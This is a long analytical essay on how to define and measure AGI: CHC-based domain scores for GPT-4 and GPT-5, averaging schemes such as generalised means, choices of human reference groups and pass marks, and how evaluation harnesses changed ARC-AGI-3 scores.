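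Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. They constructed weights that strongly favour an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a particular policy, such as always pressing the left button, but gives no more reward once the agent deviates from it. Every other environment keeps some weight, so the construction satisfies the formal requirements. With suitable weights, any policy that a computer can carry out, however foolish, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Other weights put AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest score under the original definition, arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence score is "entirely subjective". Nobody would choose such contrived weights in good faith, but researchers have not agreed on a natural reference machine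 that would rule them out.

### Ten domains from human psychology

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have largely debated general intelligence without drawing on the literature about testing people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does draw on it, taking its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. The paper counts an AI as an AGI if its cognitive skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult.

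CHC theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It is based on about a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The theory has three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering pairs of unrelated items. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning and working memory, and the top layer is a general factor called $g$. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow this structure, although some psychologists criticize it, and whether it also describes machines is a separate question.

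Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each, with 100 points counting as AGI. They left out physical abilities such as movement and touch. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits them for taking their list from earlier theory, because this keeps developers from quietly dropping the domains in which their models do badly. It distinguishes the list from their later choices, made specifically for AI, about how to adapt tests and set weights.

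Hendrycks and colleagues' adaptation is looser than an ordinary benchmark. They specify tasks, give examples and often name a dataset with a pass mark, but anyone can grade a model with the best tests available. They advise testers to rephrase questions or use similar new ones to reduce the advantage a model gets from memorised answers.

Some tests come almost directly from psychology. For inductive reasoning, a model solves Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of visual pattern puzzles, once as pictures and once as verbal descriptions. On each version, the model earns 0 points below the 50th percentile of human scores, 1 point from the 50th, and 2 points from the 90th. For adaptation, the model sorts cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning, and earns 1 point if it makes fewer than 15 errors.

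Other tests use school exams or AI benchmarks. In the science part of general knowledge, a model earns the full 2 points for top marks in any two of physics, chemistry and biology, so it can get full credit even if it can't answer any chemistry questions. In visual perception, by contrast, a model earns 2 of the 4 points if it is proficient at one of the five tasks, and the other 2 only if it is proficient at all five.

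The ten domain scores for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, are as follows.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
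| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gained 10 of its 30 additional points in visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because it could not handle images or sound in these tests. Another 13 came from reasoning and mathematics. In memory retrieval, both models produced ideas and words fluently but got none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts (hallucinations). To earn those points, a model must keep its error rate below 5 percent on a set of factual questions without internet access.

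GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage even though it can answer questions about a long document that a user has just given it. It can do this because the document is in its context window, the text it can process at one time. To test storage, a tester presents something new, such as a phone number, a limerick or a 3,000-word story. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the tester starts a new session, turns off external tools and asks about it. Hendrycks and colleagues found that neither model had any appreciable ability to remember the material. They call using huge context windows to make up for this weakness a "capability contortion", and argue that the approach becomes expensive and fails on work that requires weeks of accumulated knowledge.

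In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. Newer models are much stronger on other measures, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale estimated statistically from many benchmarks. Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4 at 126 on this index and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162. But scores on this index can't be converted into scores for the ten domains, so we can't use them to tell whether the memory score has changed.

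### Whether the domains deserve equal weight

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objected to giving every domain a weight of 10 percent. He argued that a slow system can still learn and reason over time, but one that can't retain anything new can't build on experience. He proposed weights based partly on how strongly each ability correlates with $g$ in people and partly on which abilities seem to depend on others. His illustrative version gives 14 percent to reasoning, 13 percent each to knowledge and mathematics, 12 percent each to working memory and to reading and writing, and 8 percent each to vision and hearing. Memory storage and memory retrieval get 7 percent each, and speed gets 6 percent.

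These weights raise GPT-5's score from 57 to about 64 percent, because they favour the domains where it already does well. They also slightly worsen the problem that Reynolds started with, since a system that was perfect at everything except memory storage would score 93 percent instead of 90. Correlation with $g$ shows which abilities vary together among people. Nearly all people can form new memories, so the correlation may understate how much a system would lose without that ability.

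Hendrycks and colleagues did not use such correlations because reasoning tests predict people's performance on many other tests but might not do the same for AI systems. They chose equal weights to stay neutral. Reynolds counters that equal weighting is itself a strong claim about which abilities matter. He recommends reporting both scores and how much the result changes under different assumptions.

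He also criticised testing a model only once. A model that scores 70 percent on reasoning today might score 30 percent on similar problems tomorrow, so the first result alone would exaggerate its ability. One remedy he proposed is a profile stability index, based on the correlation between a model's domain scores before and after testers change the conditions. The index would detect a model whose strengths and weaknesses had swapped, but it could miss a general decline. If every domain score fell by half, the correlation would still be perfect, so testers would also need to report the drop in scores.

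### Whether strengths can offset weaknesses

Even with different weights, an arithmetic mean lets a strong domain make up for a weak one, which is called compensation. If a system scores 100 percent in nine equally weighted domains and zero in the tenth, its arithmetic mean is 90 percent, but its geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) is zero.

Both averages belong to a family called generalised means. For $n$ scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and an exponent $p$, the generalised mean is

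$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches zero, and it is the harmonic mean at $p = -1$. As $p$ approaches negative infinity, it approaches the lowest score. For a system that scores 90 percent in one domain and 10 percent in another, these four values are 50, 30, 18 and 10 percent. Lowering $p$ therefore reduces how much the strong domain can compensate for the weak one.

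Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, declined to pick one exponent and averaged the results over the range from −1 to 1:

$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

"AUC" is the area under the curve of $M_p$ against $p$. A system with the same score in every domain has a flat curve and keeps that score, while an uneven system's curve drops as $p$ falls. Fourati applied this measure to the published domain scores, using a total of 58 percent for GPT-5 instead of 57.

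| Way of combining the scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean ($p = 1$) | 27% | 58% |
| $p = 0.5$ | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean ($p = 0$) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence-based measure | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because its memory storage score is zero. Fourati gets 16 percent by replacing zeros with a floor of one-millionth of a full score. No test result determines how large this floor should be. Making it a thousand times smaller would halve the mean to 8 percent, while raising it to 1 percent of a full score would increase the mean to about 39 percent.

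In support of the measure, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that both scores are closer to the model's 24 percent than to 58 percent. GPT-4's 7 percent is also close to the 6 percent it scored on a hard collection of reasoning tasks. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests don't share a scale. If ARC-AGI-2 had included more easy puzzles, GPT-5 could have scored nearer 58 percent without being any more coherent.

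The argument for limiting how far high scores can offset low ones is better, because some jobs need several abilities at once. Excellent mathematics won't help an assistant remember what a client decided last month. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest components, and warn that a system scoring 90 percent overall but with no memory storage would have a form of "amnesia". They recommend publishing the score for each ability beside the average. Fourati argues that the average itself should fall when an essential ability is missing, and also notes that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others. But that correlation could come from a common cause, such as health or schooling. It doesn't show that a weakness in one ability prevents someone from using the rest.

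Human cases also suggest that someone can lack an ability and still have general intelligence. A blind adult might score zero in visual processing, which would make the geometric mean of their scores zero, yet nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953. He scored above average on an intelligence test two years later, but he never lived independently again. His case supports letting strong abilities compensate for a missing one if the test is meant to measure reasoning, but counts against it if the test is meant to measure whether someone could hold down an ordinary job.

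A strict average is also more sensitive to how testers divide abilities into domains. Hendrycks and colleagues treat memory storage and retrieval as separate domains, while Reynolds notes that CHC theory has a broad factor covering both. Merging the two would leave nine domains, and GPT-5 would score 20 percent in the combined one. Its arithmetic mean would rise only from 57 to 61 percent, but its geometric mean, with no floor, would jump from zero to 54 percent.

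Pass marks within the domains make this problem worse. Fourati also calculates geometric means within each domain, which cuts GPT-5's reasoning score from 70 to 19 percent, and concludes that even 24 percent overall is optimistic. Most of that cut comes from a zero on the card-sorting test, which is worth 1 of the 10 points for reasoning. The zero means that GPT-5 didn't meet the pass mark, but it could have missed by one error or by dozens. A geometric mean treats either result as a total lack of ability, so it needs finer measurements than pass or fail.

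### Where the threshold falls

Hendrycks and colleagues set their threshold for AGI at 100 percent, where the choice of average makes no difference. Every generalised mean, with any positive weights, reaches 100 percent only when every domain does. But this threshold is extremely demanding, since a system could fail it by being unable to judge which of two musical notes is higher. People who want to declare AGI, or write it into a contract, may therefore prefer a lower threshold.

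At a threshold of 90 percent, the choice matters a great deal. If a system is perfect in nine domains, the lowest score it can have in the tenth and still pass is:

| Way of combining the scores | Lowest passing score in the tenth domain |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0% |
| Geometric mean | 35% |
| Coherence-based measure | about 36% |
| Harmonic mean | 47% |
| Lowest domain score | 90% |

A strict measure can also reverse the ranking of two systems. By Fourati's formula, the system with nine perfect domains and one zero scores about 38 percent, below a system that scores 40 percent in every domain. The first system would be far more useful for most purposes, because its users could make up for the missing ability with something like a notebook or a camera. The second might be better for a job that needed all ten abilities and didn't allow such help, if 40 percent was enough to do the job.

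The scoring method also affects how large an improvement appears. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 whose only improvement is a rise in its memory storage score from zero to 30 percent. The arithmetic mean increases by 3 points, to 61 percent, while the coherence-based score more than doubles, from 24 to about 55 percent. Someone who saw only the coherence-based score might conclude that the system had moved much closer to AGI, although it had improved in only one domain and was still poor there.

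Testers could instead set a minimum for each domain alongside a required average, much as Chojecki's gates do for planning and coordination. A rule requiring an average of 90 percent and at least 70 percent in every domain would exclude a system without memory, and a reader could see why. The minimum would need its own justification and might have to differ between domains. A speed score of 70 percent may be higher than a good researcher needs, but a memory score of 70 percent could be far too low for an assistant that manages a patient's medication.

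## Setting the human comparison and the pass mark

A minimum score of 70 percent in every domain does not show how a system compares with people. A system that scores 70 percent is well below human level if the median adult scores 95 percent on the same tasks, and well above it if the median adult scores 40 percent. To define "human level" as a number, testers need to choose a group of people, give them the tasks, and pick a point in the distribution of their scores.

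### DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a plan for doing this in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). The group includes Morris, who was first author on *Levels of AGI*, and Shane Legg. They divide general intelligence into ten faculties and, as in *Levels of AGI*, define them by what a system can do.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
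| Perception | extracting information from images, sound or text |
| Generation | producing text, speech, movements or computer actions |
| Attention | focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | acquiring knowledge and skills through experience, study or instruction |
| Memory | storing and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
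| Executive functions | planning, resisting impulses and switching strategies |
| Problem solving | finding solutions to problems in particular fields |
| Social cognition | interpreting social information and responding appropriately |

Problem solving and social cognition are composites, because each draws on several of the other eight faculties. The list overlaps with the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues took from CHC theory, but it includes knowledge under memory and has separate entries for attention, metacognition and social cognition. It leaves out speed, which Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do, but acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate these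 links.

The protocol has three stages:

1. Testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should target specific abilities, vary in format, and include some that are easy for people but hard for machines. Testers should keep them private, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school degree.
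3. Testers calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms in each faculty. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

Because a profile has no grand total, testers don't have to settle whether strength in one faculty can offset weakness in another. They still have to combine the results of the tasks within each faculty. Burnell and colleagues leave open whether to aggregate the scores directly or use an item-response model, which estimates each task's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together.

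They describe the profiles of three hypothetical systems. A system below the human median in at least one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses". A system above the median in all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. They would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from that result, because even a representative sample would miss part of the human range. They don't say which profile would count as AGI, so the framework provides a scale but no pass mark.

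Each position in a profile is an estimate, and Burnell and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty. The first is the quality of the tasks, since confusing prompts or a narrow set of tasks make the results less informative. The second is construct validity. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, for example, its score measures search rather than memory. The third is randomness, because a model can give very different answers to the same question.

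DeepMind considered existing tests weakest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest for new tests of these five abilities on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes. One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, which checks whether a model declines to answer when its confidence is low. *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (Eros Innovation, 2026) reports that the company's researchers ran GAUGE on eight models but gives no results for people.

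Turn Bench won a prize for executive functions in a DeepMind hackathon. In one set of its games, a player gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, wrote during one game that committing to the farm had been "a critical mistake" and then kept building it. In another set, the player has to discover which creatures beat which. One of the two designers, zxsimon, writes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* that all five people who tried that set found it quite trivial. Results from five people can suggest that a game is easy but can't show where a model falls in the human range. The contest has added tasks for the first stage of the protocol, but the second stage still needs much larger samples of people.

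### Choosing the group of people

The same system can be average or above average depending on whom the testers recruit. Suppose half of all adults have an upper secondary education, and a system outperforms 50 percent of that half and 80 percent of the other half. It would be at the 50th percentile of DeepMind's reference group but the 65th percentile of all adults.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) treats the whole world population as the ideal reference group but acknowledges problems with this choice. Large countries such as India and China could dominate the results. A sample of all ages and states of health would also include babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, making "human level" easier to reach than in a comparison with healthy, educated people.

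For specialised tasks, a comparison with all adults can be almost meaningless. Hardly anyone can translate Finnish into Japanese, so a system that gets a few phrases right would beat more than 99 percent of adults. Levels of AGI avoids this by comparing the system with people who have the skill, but evaluators then have to decide who counts as skilled. The median score would be far lower among people who have studied both languages for a year than among professional translators.

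Tests of scientific ability often compare models with experts. For *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of experiments, researchers recruited a group in which 74.4 percent held doctorates, and matched each person's field to the questions. About 49 percent specialised in biology, 33 percent in chemistry and 18 percent in physics. These percentages would fit a group of 39 people with only seven physicists, so the "expert level" for physics may depend on very few people.

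*TasteVal* (2026) compares models with 24 experienced researchers at designing experiments and interpreting the results. The testers paid each researcher to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This baseline is demanding, and it gets harder to beat as more experts attempt the task. If experts' results are random draws from one distribution, the best of $n$ attempts falls on average at the $100n/(n+1)$th percentile of that distribution. That is the 67th percentile for two attempts and the 91st for ten. A system at the 80th percentile would usually beat the best of two experts but lose to the best of ten.

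Testers also have to decide what tools the human participants may use. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving them at least the same tools as the AI. In *TasteVal*, the experts and the models directed the same AI coding agent, but the rules barred the experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. This rule suits a test of the experts' own judgement. A company deciding whether to replace its researchers would need a different comparison, because its researchers can use AI for everything. But a baseline of people using the best available AI rises with every new model, and a system might never pass it even if it could do all the work of an unaided expert.

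### The quality of the human data

Many benchmarks have no human comparison. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark papers, found a human baseline in 146 papers and none in 305. The answer key can also be a poor guide to how people perform. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) compared people's judgements with the answers that several common benchmarks count as correct, and found that the two often disagreed. A system with a perfect score on such a benchmark would agree with the benchmark's designers but might not answer as most people do.

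Readers need to know how testers obtained any human baseline. In 2025 Wei, Paskov and colleagues published a checklist for human baselines and used it to review 115 of them. They concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to compare people and AI reliably. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how testers recruited them and how much time participants had. It also asks for any important differences between the human and AI tests, and asks developers who have no human baseline to explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the whole standard and found that the reports included many of the recommended details inconsistently and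 omitted a few altogether.

The choice of human standard and the method of averaging the AI's attempts can affect the result. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, two people attempted each task with a flexible limit of four hours. The AI's score was the mean of three successful builds. On most tasks it scored below the better human attempt, and on three it did no better than either person. On the others, the verdict may depend on which person testers choose as the standard. Averaging only successful builds would also favour the AI if some of its attempts had failed.

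A test can also change when researchers turn an experiment designed for people into a prompt for a model. To limit this, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote each experiment in *CogGym* once, in a format that software turns into both the web page for people and the prompt for the model. They converted 258 experiments on common-sense reasoning from 100 published papers. Many of the questions, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome, have no correct answer, so Wu and colleagues measured how closely models' answers matched people's.

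The best model scored 0.59 on experiments that used only text, on a scale where 1 means that the model's average answers track people's perfectly. Two halves of the human participants scored 0.93 when compared with each other, so the model was much further from people than people were from each other. But this score measures how closely a model resembles people, which is different from how able it is. A model that avoided a common human bias might do better on a reasoning test and worse on this one.

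### What a sample of people can show

The uncertainties that Burnell and colleagues list do not include the luck of the draw in selecting the human participants, which is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a system outperforms all 500 people in a random sample. If a fraction $p$ of the population could beat it, the chance of missing all of them would be

$$(1-p)^{500}$$

This chance falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about 0.006. Testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that no more than about 0.6 percent of the population can beat the system. In a population of 5 billion adults, that could be up to about 30 million people.

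A larger sample lowers this limit but never brings it to zero. Lowering it to one person in a million would take about 3 million participants. Sampling therefore can't show that a system is "better than all humans", the condition for the top level in Levels of AGI. Chess avoids the problem because tournaments identify the best players, so a machine can play the champion, but there are no such tournaments for attention or social cognition. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the highest score in the sample, but point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

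Percentiles close to 99 are easier to estimate, but only with a large sample. If a system truly outperforms a fraction $q$ of the population, the standard error of the estimate from $n$ people, meaning its typical random error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

For $q = 0.99$, the standard error is 1 percentage point with 100 people and about 0.3 points with 1,000. If one person in a sample of 100 beats the system, the 95 percent confidence interval for the system's percentile runs from about 94.6 to almost 100. If 10 people in 1,000 do, the interval narrows to about 98.2 to 99.5.

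These calculations assume a random sample. People who volunteer for several hours of tests may differ from those who don't, and recruiting more volunteers would not correct for that.

### Above the median in everything

Few people score above the median in all ten faculties, though such a profile may sound ordinary. If the faculties were independent, the share of people above all ten medians would be $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1 percent. People who do well in one faculty tend to do well in others, which raises the share. If every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, the share is about 9 percent.

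A simple model gives this result. Each person receives eleven independent random draws from the same distribution, a shared draw $Z_0$ and one draw for each faculty, $Z_1$ to $Z_{10}$. The person's score in faculty $i$ is

$$X_i = Z_i - Z_0$$

The shared draw accounts for half the variance of every score, so any two scores correlate at 0.5. Each score has a median of zero, so a person is above the median in all ten faculties exactly when $Z_0$ is the smallest of the eleven draws. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability of this is 1/11, or about 9 percent.

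By the same reasoning, another 9 percent of people are below the median in everything. The remaining 82 percent are above it in some faculties and below it in others. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above all ten medians can match at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but a system just above every median would outperform only about 9 percent of people in all ten. If the standard for "significant cognitive weaknesses" were applied to people, about nine in ten would have them.

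The 99th-percentile profile is far stricter. With the same correlations and normally distributed scores, only about one person in 100,000 would have it, so a sample of 1,000 people would probably include no one who did. A threshold this demanding might make sense for a system that has to do many different people's jobs, but calling it the level of a typical person would be misleading.

### How examiners set a pass mark

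When setting a pass mark, examining bodies usually start from what someone needs to know to do the job safely. Percentiles would be an odd basis for licensing doctors, because if a medical school failed the bottom half of every class, a student's result would depend on their classmates, and half of a very weak class would still qualify.

William Angoff, an American testing specialist, described a now widely used way of turning this into a number in 1971. The UK's General Medical Council uses the Angoff method for a test that many doctors trained abroad take before practising in Britain. A panel of judges who know the job first agree on a description of the borderline candidate, who is only just good enough to pass. For each question, each judge then estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. Adding up one judge's estimates gives the score that the judge expects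 from a borderline candidate, and the average across judges is the pass mark. Here is an example with five questions and three judges:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| **Expected score** | **3.30** | **2.60** | **2.95** |

The average is 2.95 out of 5, or 59 percent, so a candidate needs three correct answers to pass. Judge A alone would have set the mark at 66 percent and Judge B at 52 percent. With so few judges, the standard error of the mark is about 4 percentage points. Real panels are usually larger, and the judges often revise their estimates after discussing them and looking at how actual candidates performed. If next year's questions are harder, the judges' estimates and the pass mark should both fall, so that candidates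 face roughly the same standard.

To set a pass mark for an AI level such as Competent AGI, someone would first have to decide what a pass will be used for, because ending a contract might call for a different mark than letting a system work unsupervised. They would also need judges with no stake in the result, a private pool of tasks, and a description of a system that would only just pass.

Describing the borderline system would be the hardest part. Judges for a medical exam have usually taught or worked with many borderline candidates, but nobody has worked with a system that everyone agrees is a borderline AGI. The judges would also have little basis for estimating how such a system would do on any given task, because a model's abilities don't necessarily correlate the way a person's do.

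Testers could instead base the pass mark on a borderline person, such as a barely adequate accountant. Judges might estimate the chance that this accountant would complete each task, and testers could check the estimates by giving the tasks to accountants whose supervisors rate them as barely adequate. A system that reached the mark would do as well on the test as someone only just good enough for the job. Testers would still need to find out whether it did as well on the job, for example by comparing the work of systems just above and just below the mark.

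### Whether the mark is arbitrary

Any pass mark is a convention. Gene Glass, an American education researcher, argued in 1978 that methods for setting standards are either plainly arbitrary or start from arbitrary premises. The Angoff method produces a precise number, but that number is an average of opinions.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* compares using human data to fix a scale with choosing the metre or the degree Celsius as a unit. On this view, the choice of scale matters less than how well testers can place different people and systems on it. This argument supports a choice of scale better than a choice of pass mark, because switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the temperature unchanged, whereas lowering a pass mark from 59 to 52 percent changes which scores pass.

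The legal alcohol limit for drivers is a closer comparison. The limit is 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood in England and 50 in Scotland, so a driver with 65 breaks the law only in Scotland. Both limits are public and apply to every driver, and there is good evidence that crashes become more likely as blood alcohol rises, though neither number marks a natural boundary between safe and dangerous driving. Testers could treat an AGI threshold the same way if they published the reference group, the tasks and the pass mark in advance, and applied them to every developer's systems. OpenAI and Microsoft could have used such a threshold in their contract even if they disagreed about what intelligence is.

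## Running the test: settings, tools and repeated tries

The same model can score very differently depending on how testers run it, so whether it passes can depend on the setup even when the pass mark is published in advance. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 games with one setup and 99.9 percent with another, so it would have failed an 80 percent pass mark with the first and passed with the second.

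### Intelligence as efficiency

The ARC-AGI tests come from François Chollet, an AI researcher who proposed in 2019 to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes an AGI as a system that can learn new skills efficiently and solve problems that nobody designed or trained it for. If one person learns to play decent chess in a month and another takes ten years to reach the same level, the faster learner is more intelligent by this measure.

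ARC-AGI-1, also from 2019, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The test taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and none needs more background knowledge than a four-year-old has. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format. They take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the earlier ones. The winning entry in that year's public competition solved 24 percent of them. A year later the winner solved 91.25 percent, as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

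### The games and the human reference

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves until the player does.

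*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper in which the ARC Prize Foundation describes the test, measures efficiency in actions. If people need $h$ actions to finish a level and the AI needs $a$, the AI's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An AI that takes 20 actions on a level where people take 10 gets 25 percent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. Taking fewer actions than people earns slightly more than 100 percent for a level, but no game can score above 100 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. An AI that finishes only the first three levels, at the human pace, scores 40 percent. One that finishes the whole game but takes twice as many actions as people on every level scores 25 percent.

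To find $h$, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The reference for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number finished.

This reference excludes everyone who got stuck. If four of ten people finish a hard level, the reference is the third-best result, and an AI that matches it has done better than seven of the ten people who started the game. A score of 100 percent is therefore well above what a typical participant achieves.

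### What the model can remember between moves

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the foundation gave models no tools and only a short prompt telling them that they were playing a game and should win. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. The foundation kept the harness, the software around the model, simple because it did not want to credit a model with the ingenuity of the people who had built its harness. It had seen a more elaborate harness from Duke University raise Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but leave it at 0 on another.

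OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the simple harness lowered models' scores. The company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 percent on the official test. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted its oldest parts.

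OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long. With both changes, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, and it reported only the combined effect of the two changes. But neither setting contains advice about the games, and OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. The foundation's objection to hand-built harnesses is therefore much weaker here.

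In September, the ARC Prize Foundation ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which condenses earlier context. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on 55 unpublished games at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before acting.

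| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

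In the Standard harness, the effort setting alone can determine whether Astra passes. With a pass mark of 50 percent, it passes at the three highest settings and fails at the other three. In the adapter, effort hardly matters, and Astra scores 34 points higher there with no reasoning effort than it does in the Standard harness at maximum effort. With no reasoning effort, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain may come from how the adapter manages a long conversation.

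Whether Astra has reached human level depends on both the harness and the human baseline used for comparison. In the adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human reference on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. In the Standard harness, it scored 62.7 percent, well below that reference. But OpenAI estimates that the average human participant scored only 48 percent on the public games, which are easier than the unpublished ones, so Astra probably did better than the average participant even in the Standard harness.

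Counting actions also measures only one kind of efficiency. The paper uses actions to stand in for data, time, computing and risk, which it calls an "opinionated decision." Astra's 99.9 percent run cost about $342 per game, while the foundation paid participants roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. If "as efficiently as a human" referred to money, Astra would have failed by a factor of about 27.

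Newer models show the same pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 70.3 percent in the Standard harness and 100 percent with an adapter, according to Faisal. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 and 97.5 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness with 81.2 percent. If the threshold were 80 percent, it would be the only one of the three to pass in that harness, but the other two would pass with their adapters. Moving from the older GPT model to Astra added less than 8 points in the Standard harness, while changing the harness had added 37 points to the older model's score.

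### Rating the model or the whole system

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the first figure came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged making this mistake in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the Standard harness, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

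TNW objects that the 99.9 percent score came from an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. The objection is only partly right, because any developer can switch on the same features. Anyone who uses Astra through ChatGPT or Codex is also using a system with retained reasoning and compaction.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a common interface allows a fair comparison between developers, and that a future AGI should be able to win the games without special help. The foundation can also read the notes in the Standard harness. It can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so it can't check what the model carried from one move to the next.

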